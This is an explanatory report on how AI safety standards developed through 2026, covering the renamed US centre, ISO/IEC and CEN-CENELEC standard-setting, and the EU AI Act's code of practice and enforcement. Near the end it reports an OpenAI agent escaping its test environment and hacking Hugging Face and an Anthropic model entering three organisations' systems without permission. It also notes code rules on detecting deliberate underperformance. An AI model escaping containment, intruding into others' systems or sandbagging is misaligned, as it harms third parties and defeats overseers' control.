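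### CAISI at the end of 2026

In September Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with AI companies and officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). As a result, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre had bigger problems than its new name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why. Two former officials anonymously told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that this would let politics or industry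 influence the findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but the case for NIST in 2023 had rested heavily on its distance from politics.

The centre has still produced useful material for standards. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, published a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered around half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, and showed no sign of refusing more often when the risk was high and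 the benefit low.

Scale kept the questions private. The benchmark is easy to repeat and measures safeguards as well as knowledge, but it does not set a score at which a model is considered too dangerous. Scale's head of policy said that such decisions belong to the government. The partnership began in February 2025 and took 20 months to produce its first benchmark. During that time, the leading developers each released several generations of models.

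On 24 November 2026 the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do. OpenAI and RAND had run into this problem almost three years before. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST has also continued to act as a convener, and more than 400 people attended its May workshop on handling AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November. The next steps in that announcement include updating the agency's cybersecurity guidance and exploring new resources for model developers, so a protocol for reporting AI accidents is still some way off.

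Congress may establish the centre in law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had signed the December 2023 letter of concern. If the bill became law, a president could not abolish the centre by revoking an order, although the White House could still choose its leaders and pressure them.

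The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the current budget and about a quarter of what Britain spends. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many specially qualified technical experts the centre could hire.

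## Could the formal standards bodies write them in time?

NIST can draft a standard, but only a formal standards body can turn the draft into an international standard. The main international bodies for AI are ISO and IEC. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers nearly everything else. Their members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and ANSI in the United States. Since 2017, ISO and IEC have run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe through a joint committee called JTC 21.

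By December 2026, neither committee had published a standard limiting the capabilities a frontier model may have. JTC 21 is the best evidence of how fast the formal process can go, because it had a request from the European Commission, a deadline, EU funding and hundreds of experts. It still took almost three and a half years to bring one standard into legal effect, and that standard covered an easier subject than frontier safety.

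### From proposal to publication

An ISO standard usually takes about three years. These are the main stages, with typical times:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member proposes a standard, and the committee's members vote on whether to start and offer experts | About 3 months |
| Drafting | A working group of experts writes the text, and the committee comments on one or more drafts | 1 to 2 years |
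| Enquiry | National bodies consult people at home, vote and send comments | 3 months, plus about 2 for translation |
| Revision | The working group goes through the comments | Several months |
| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the finished text | 2 months |

At ISO, each country has one vote. A draft passes the enquiry if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it, leaving out abstentions, and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. CEN and CENELEC have similar stages but give larger countries more weight. Once they adopt a European standard, their 34 national members must publish it as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

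Much of the time it takes to produce a formal standard is spent waiting. SC 42 has been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for how AI systems should log events. ISO registered the enquiry draft on 17 September 2025, but the ballot was not due to open until 18 November, after translation, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to publish. The ballot ran until 10 February 2026, so this stage took nearly five months. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed the standard as under development in July.

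ISO and CEN do not pay the experts who write the drafts. Employers usually cover their time and travel, and some national bodies charge for membership. In a talk included in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), the ETUC called this business model "pay to play". Unlike a trade union, a company that must meet a standard to sell its product gets something back for the expense. The ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff overseeing all its standards work, from face masks to AI. When it decides whether to join a committee, one of its criteria is whether it can afford to stay for several years.

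The ETUC can send experts to European working groups and comment on drafts. It can also attach a formal opinion to a ballot for every voter to see, but the opinion does not count towards the result. To influence the vote, the ETUC would have to work through the 34 national bodies, and it does not have enough experts to send one to each. EU grants cover part of the cost. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that the ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards.

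### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it.

The organisation must write an AI policy, give people clear responsibilities, and assess and address its AI risks. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation.

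All of this concerns process, and the organisation chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it does under NIST's framework. If a frontier developer listed help with biological weapons among its risks, an auditor would check that the company had assessed the risk, recorded the result and followed its own rules, but would have no external limit to compare the result with. The certificate Anthropic obtained in January 2025 covers the company's management system and does not establish that any particular Claude model was safe to release.

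A limit on dangerous capabilities would also have made little sense in this document, because a hospital that buys scheduling software can apply for the same certificate as a company that trains frontier models. A limit on how much a model can help with pathogens would be irrelevant to the hospital. SC 42 could have written a separate standard for frontier developers, but its national delegations would then have had to agree on a numerical limit that could not be determined with the evaluation science available.

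ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough even for the EU's rules on more ordinary AI. The Commission considered it as the quality management standard for the AI Act but ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the meaning of risk and the purpose of the system. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include a failed product launch, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. JTC 21 therefore had to write a new standard.

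ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC, which left it more of the work to do alone. Joint work might have avoided some duplication, but it would have given countries outside Europe a say in documents that support an EU law.

### The Commission's request

The Commission sent its request, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. JTC 21 had existed since June 2021, with the Danish standards body as its secretariat (CEN-CENELEC, *Business Plan for JTC 21*, 2022). The request covered ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules).

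These standards are for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or helping the police, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as machinery. Being very capable does not by itself put a frontier model in this category.

A finished European standard gains special status under the Act only after the Commission has checked it, found it satisfactory and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a company following the standard's clauses complies with the corresponding articles of the Act, as listed in an annex. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Companies can still ignore the standard and show compliance another way, usually at greater cost.

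For this review, the Commission uses a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance objectively. These conditions are sensible for a document that shifts the burden of proof, but they would have ruled out most of the dangerous capability tests of 2023 and 2024, which were hard to reproduce.

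Responsibility for the content is less clear than the procedure. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they produce it. A year later, replying to the Ombudsman, it stressed that it monitors the drafting closely, with seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21, but maintained that it had no power to interfere in the technical content so long as the standard fitted the law. Its position is roughly that of the US electricity regulator, which can send a standard back but cannot rewrite it. The Act does let the Commission issue its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

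### Who may read the standards

Standards bodies fund part of their work by selling their standards, which becomes awkward when those standards have legal effects. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled for the groups. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosing them.

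For AI, the ruling means that people affected by a cited standard should be able to read it without paying. It helps them much less while experts are still writing the standard. CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to the bodies taking part, and the Commission argues that drafts, agendas and minutes fall outside the ruling because they have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was less sure. In her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

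Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigated a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory about secrecy and the influence of large technology companies on JTC 21. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful. But she pressed for more openness in the drafting in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, published on 27 November 2026, when the first standard already had legal effect.

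### How the dates slipped

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for the standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC expect to finish in 2026 |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces its request and extends the deadline |
| September 2025 | JTC 21's secretariat expects the first standards in the second half of 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming for the end of 2026 |
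| July 2026 | One of the requested standards is out, and the EU postpones its high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites that standard while work continues on the others |

Accounts of the June 2025 deadline differ. The secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) give August 2026, while the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for nearly everything they had agreed to write.

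The drafts were in poor shape about two months before the original deadline. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them and found basic problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

Of the ten standards, the one on risk management is the closest to frontier safety. According to the December 2025 issue of ETUC's newsletter, the working group was still dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft and hoped to finish by mid-December. To save time, it had set aside contributions towards a catalogue of actual risks, which it planned to take up in 2026. The standard was still in development in July 2026.

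Other drafts had setbacks. The cybersecurity group finished its discussions in autumn 2025 and showed its text to the Commission, which found enough problems that the group began a comprehensive rewrite. The first part of a standard on trustworthiness was due to enter public enquiry in January 2026, but by July the committee had split it into three parts, and all three were still in development.

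### Why it took so long

The people involved explain the delays differently, and most of their explanations are probably right. The secretariat told the Council that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The Commission told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise.

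In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith, chair of the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith calls JTC 21 the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the standards community has seen. About 200 people registered for the November meeting. Broad participation makes a standard more legitimate, but each additional participant may raise objections that the drafters have to answer.

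In an article on the delays, Smith also points out that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". That is awkward for a consensus committee, which can choose among existing practices but has no laboratory for developing new ones.

Late standards are also common in the EU. Smith mentions a cement standard that has been under revision for over a decade, and radio equipment, which had no harmonised standard for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025. JTC 21 does not look unusually slow by comparison. Anyone who planned in 2023 to rely on the formal standards bodies should have expected a similar delay.

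### The emergency measures

In October 2025 the boards that supervise technical work at CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active on JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual final vote. Two weeks earlier the boards had postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

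Skipping the final vote saves about two months, and probably several more of revision beforehand, because comments from the enquiry would go into the next version of the standard. But suppose a national body votes yes while warning that a robustness test gives misleading results for some kinds of system. Normally the working group would deal with the warning before the final vote. Under the emergency rules, the faulty test could stay in the published standard, and if the Commission cited that standard, companies could rely on it until a revision came out.

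Some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the decisions, and JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. The small drafting group is hard to reconcile with the main reason for using a formal body, which is that no small group controls the text. CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would still see and comment on each draft, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission also decided to assess every requested standard before its enquiry, which should catch some mistakes earlier.

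EN 18286, on quality management, was the standard that did get completed. The working group agreed on its draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC had published the standard by July. Even with the drafters' unanimous agreement, it took a year for the Commission to announce the standard's citation in the Official Journal, which it did on 19 October, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión*.

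EN 18286 is a process standard, covering how a company organises its work. The standards that depend more on measurement, such as those on bias and datasets, were still unfinished. The risk management standard was also unfinished, even though it is mostly about process, so the difficulty of measurement can't fully explain why the work was incomplete.

### The law waits for the standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, and a year later to AI in regulated products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among the causes.

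The Commission wanted the rules to start six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other tools were available, or on set final dates if that took too long. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, Parliament and the Council rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

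They had good reason to reject the Commission's plan, which would have given a committee that includes companies subject to the rules some influence over when the rules began. However, the fixed dates are the same as the final dates in that plan, so companies get the longest delay even if the standards arrive sooner.

The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to "the delayed preparation of standards". It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the first of the old deadlines.

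The EU did not strictly have to wait for the standards. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews in April 2025 that they "are not mandatory" and that companies could develop high-risk systems without them (Kroet, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). But legislators were unwilling to enforce broad requirements before anyone had written the details. Under the American proposals of 2023, Congress could likewise have passed a licensing law promptly and then found that nobody was ready to apply it without standards.

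### Standards for the most capable models

The AI Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and M/593 does not cover them. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. It relies on a code of practice, which it describes in its guidance as a similar practical tool, although only a harmonised standard can bring the presumption of conformity.

SC 42's work has moved a little closer to frontier safety. Its projects include a technical specification on red-teaming, guidance on the risks of generative AI and a common format for reporting AI incidents. All three were still in development in July 2026. A shared red-teaming method would help auditors compare different companies' tests.

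Ziosi and colleagues suggest that a proper frontier standard should add rules on when a developer must bring in outside experts. It should also set out in advance what a bad result can lead to, such as stronger safeguards, a halt to development or a decision not to release the model. General risk standards rarely provide for outside testing, and the main ones do not explicitly cover incident reporting, so the developers' own frameworks go further on both points.

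The best argument for giving this work to ISO and IEC is legitimacy. SC 42 has both American and Chinese members, which NIST and the Frontier Model Forum cannot match. World Trade Organization rules generally require countries to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so an ISO standard could spread further than American guidance. People who don't belong to a standards body can usually comment on a draft at the enquiry stage.

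Few people know how to draw dangerous capabilities out of a frontier model, and many of them work for the developers or for government testing bodies. Three years on a committee is a lot to ask of them, particularly when their methods may be obsolete before the final vote. JTC 21 ran short of experts even for standards on more ordinary AI. Secrecy is also a problem, because dozens of national bodies must see a draft before they vote on it. If the committee kept the questions in a biological weapons test confidential, the delegations would approve the test without seeing its most sensitive part.

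Revising a standard may be a bigger obstacle than writing the first edition. ISO's usual review of ISO/IEC 42001 is not due until 2028. A committee can start a revision early, but the revision has to go through most of the same stages as the first edition.

Formal standards bodies can move quickly when someone else has done the drafting. The British government drafted a code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI, consulted the public on it in 2024, and published it in January 2025. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, issued a technical specification based on the code that April.

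## Why did the EU use a code of practice for the most capable models?

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025, and a formal standard would have come years too late to explain them. A code of practice was quicker to write. It was also more politically acceptable, because three of the EU's largest countries had wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties.

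### The negotiation of late 2023

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated particular uses of AI and barely addressed general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for binding duties on developers of foundation models, such as assessing and reducing foreseeable risks. That autumn Spain, which led the talks for the national governments, favoured a tiered approach with the strictest duties for the most powerful models.

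France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper in November, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have published model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails, and would at first have faced no penalties for breaking a code. The three governments argued that the risks come from how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. They also had companies to protect, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were among Europe's few hopes of competing with American developers. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and lobbying against strict rules.

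Parliament's negotiators refused to drop binding duties. They had a good argument, since a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't see how the developer trained the model or find its hidden flaws. Rules for applications alone would have put the burden of compliance on such firms, which were least able to meet it. The two sides reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023.

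The deal kept the legal duties and gave codes a smaller role. Article 53 of the Act covers documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data for all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could affect the EU on a large scale. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested.

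Article 55 covers all this in a few lines. It requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", although nobody had standardised the tests for dangerous capabilities. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must therefore arrange codes of practice that supply the detail. Developers can rely on a code until a harmonised standard exists. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, which gave developers a reason to take part.

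### Nine months of drafting

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The nine included Markus Anderljung, who had called for safety standards in 2023 without saying who should write them, and Marta Ziosi, who led the comparison of company frameworks with international standards. The other four experts wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright, according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

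The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and finished on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties applied. The code still took little more than nine months, less than a quarter of the time spent on the EU's first harmonised AI standard. It was probably faster mainly because participants commented but did not vote. The chairs decided what went in, and the Commission and a board of national representatives then judged whether the code was adequate.

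Participants had trouble telling whether their suggestions would be adopted. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned that suggestions they had taken up might not remain in the final text. An unchanged clause might be one they had not yet addressed.

Model developers had better access than most other participants. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up a code, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". In practice, the developers got their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which had also complained about the formal standards committee, and the German group LobbyControl objected that this was privileged access. The chairs had a reason to meet developers separately, because a testing rule is useless if no developer can carry it out. But the developers could also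 use those meetings to argue against rules that were feasible but expensive.

Several changes between drafts favored the companies. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators and said readers should not expect them to return. Those indicators would have given auditors numbers to check, and the chairs offered stricter reporting instead. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk also fell, from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code, but this overstates the change because one commitment can contain many requirements.

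The code also made compliance somewhat easier for smaller firms. In November 2024, ACT, a trade association for app developers, asked for ready-made templates and lighter duties for small companies (ACT 2024). The code's third draft introduced a standard documentation form, and the final safety chapter lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports.

Civil society groups were most upset about the code's treatment of discrimination. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies should merely consider, and members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission. The final text compromises by leaving discrimination off the compulsory list but requiring each signatory to look for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

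Industry groups argued that the Act nowhere requires outside assessment of models, but the final code kept it in most cases. Expert opinion supported the chairs' position. In a survey reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce the risk, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible.

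### What the safety chapter requires

Suppose a developer that has signed the safety chapter is preparing a model that might help people make biological weapons. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out roughly the following steps for the developer.

The developer must complete its safety framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it, and review it at least once a year after release. In the framework, the developer must also forecast when it will have a model that crosses its next risk level. Most of the 2023 lists included nothing similar.

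To identify risks, every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Including loss of control goes beyond NIST's draft guidelines, which dealt only with deliberate misuse.

The developer evaluates the model with methods that are at least "state of the art". Its testers must try as hard as the attackers in the scenarios would, using further training, better prompts and extra software. They must also try to rule out that the model is deliberately underperforming. Where appropriate, they should get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.

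The British list of 2023 asked only for "sufficient time" for outside testers. The code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, but only as an example, so a developer could still defend a shorter period. The code also mentions large enough samples and statistical power as ways to show that a result is sound, but sets no minimum for either. A developer could therefore still run an uplift trial too small to detect a doubling of risk, though it would have to describe the trial to the AI Office.

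The term "state of the art" keeps the text from going out of date. The code defines best practice as what the developers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art as the research frontier beyond that. Companies therefore can't satisfy the code by all agreeing on a low level of effort. But somebody has to establish where the frontier lies each time, and the developers know that better than the AI Office does.

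Independent experts must also evaluate the model, with enough access, information and time. The code is more specific than the British list about independence, which it defines as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is no more dangerous than an existing "safe reference model", or if the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

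The first exception is generous, because any model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the reference without going through the code's own assessment, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This matters little for a company's most advanced new model, which will usually score higher than anything from mid-2025. The second exception could matter more, because few people can test for biological weapons risks and a company in a hurry may not look very hard for qualified testers, though it must allow for the extra uncertainty if it goes without them.

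After releasing a model, the developer gives a suitable number of outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with minimal safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules for reporting problems, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, which it judges using risk tiers it sets based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must be above the model's current level, and the developer must add a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, and hold back or withdraw it as necessary.

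The code does not say where any tier should begin or how large the margin should be, so two companies with very different risk tolerances could both follow it, as they could with NIST's framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this but points out that companies must set their criteria in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

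That protection is limited, because a company could still raise a tier a month before a model is due to cross it. The company would have to record how and why in a change log and send the new version to the AI Office. The embarrassment of such an entry might deter some companies, and the Commission could question them about it.

The developer must also justify its tiers and tell the AI Office when its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Ziosi and colleagues had found that many company frameworks lacked this reasoning. With it, a regulator can at least see when two companies set different limits on acceptable risk and ask the laxer one why.

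The code requires developers to protect their models from theft by insiders and by outside hackers comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and an existing attack infrastructure. This is the chapter's closest equivalent to a performance standard, since a hired team could test the defenses by trying to break in. The developer decides which stronger attackers, such as a foreign intelligence service, it expects to face. A model is exempt from the security commitment if people can already download a more capable one.

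By the time a developer releases a model, it gives the AI Office a report with its test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and its reasons for releasing the model. For its most capable models, the developer generally updates the report every six months. The release does not need the AI Office's approval. The Office may let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer provides a shorter one in the meantime.

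If something goes wrong later, fixed deadlines apply from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

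An inspector can easily check these deadlines. But most of the chapter is a process standard that lets the developer decide how much risk is too much. The chairs could have set a numerical limit, but they were writing a voluntary document that the companies had to be willing to sign.

### What a signature is worth

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they showed compliance another way. The Act also lets the Commission take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

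Signing the code doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. According to the code's objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could accept that a company did everything in the code and still find that it broke the law. This seems unlikely now that the Commission has declared the code adequate. The Commission would be more likely to argue that the company had not followed one of the chapter's many vague clauses.

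Companies that don't sign the code have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means. They can sign later, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets no deadline.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European developers whose interests had figured in the 2023 dispute, also signed. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow down AI in Europe. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

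Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about outside evaluation, which Article 55 does not mention, though evaluating a model properly may well require it. Opposition also came from Europe. Earlier that month, the heads of dozens of European companies had asked the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list of signatories.

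Most of the companies on the list have probably never trained a model that the safety chapter covers. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to adjust it. They also wanted the code reviewed regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

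The AI Office now chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the code. This should help companies interpret vague clauses the same way, and it gives them a continuing say in what those clauses mean.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's availability in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

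The Commission had made some preparations. On 1 June it appointed a 60-member panel of independent scientists, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A regulation in force since 10 August specifies how developers must give access to a model and how the Commission selects outside experts to examine it (reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

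The AI Office had fewer staff than the code's drafters wanted. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The drafters had called for 100 in the safety unit alone and 200 for the Act as a whole. They thought quality mattered as much as numbers, and praised Britain's AI Security Institute for using higher pay and its own headhunters to hire from the leading laboratories. The AI Office needs people who could have run a company's tests themselves, because it must judge whether those tests are state of the art.

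The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, on their purpose. The Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models stop people or AI from stealing them, how much access outside evaluators get, and how the companies monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can then be fined.

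These questions follow the code closely, and non-signatories can probably expect the same ones. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes that the AI Office expects developers either to have signed the code or to have met its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents such developers and has dealt with the AI Office directly. If this conclusion is right, the code already works as a benchmark for companies that rejected it, including Meta.

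Two accidents that summer were harder for the AI Office to handle. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations without permission. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so the complaint may be about whether the notification or the blog post came first.

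The Commission's tone hardened in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the scientific panel about models escaping control. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

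It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that its exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market excludes them. The Commission can answer that the Act requires developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which its guidelines treat as starting with the main training run. The exemption makes much more sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory than for an agent that has broken into another company's computers.

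The code clearly covers development and lists isolated test environments among its security measures. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could not punish a signatory whose model escaped during testing, even though the signatory had promised to manage that risk. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a finding against either company.

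## Could the AI companies write the standards themselves?

AI companies advised on the EU's code, but independent experts wrote it. The companies could also have written standards without any government, and might have done this through the Frontier Model Forum, the association they formed in July 2023. The Forum has mostly published accounts of what its members already do. In 2026 three of its founders began planning a stronger body.

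### The Frontier Model Forum

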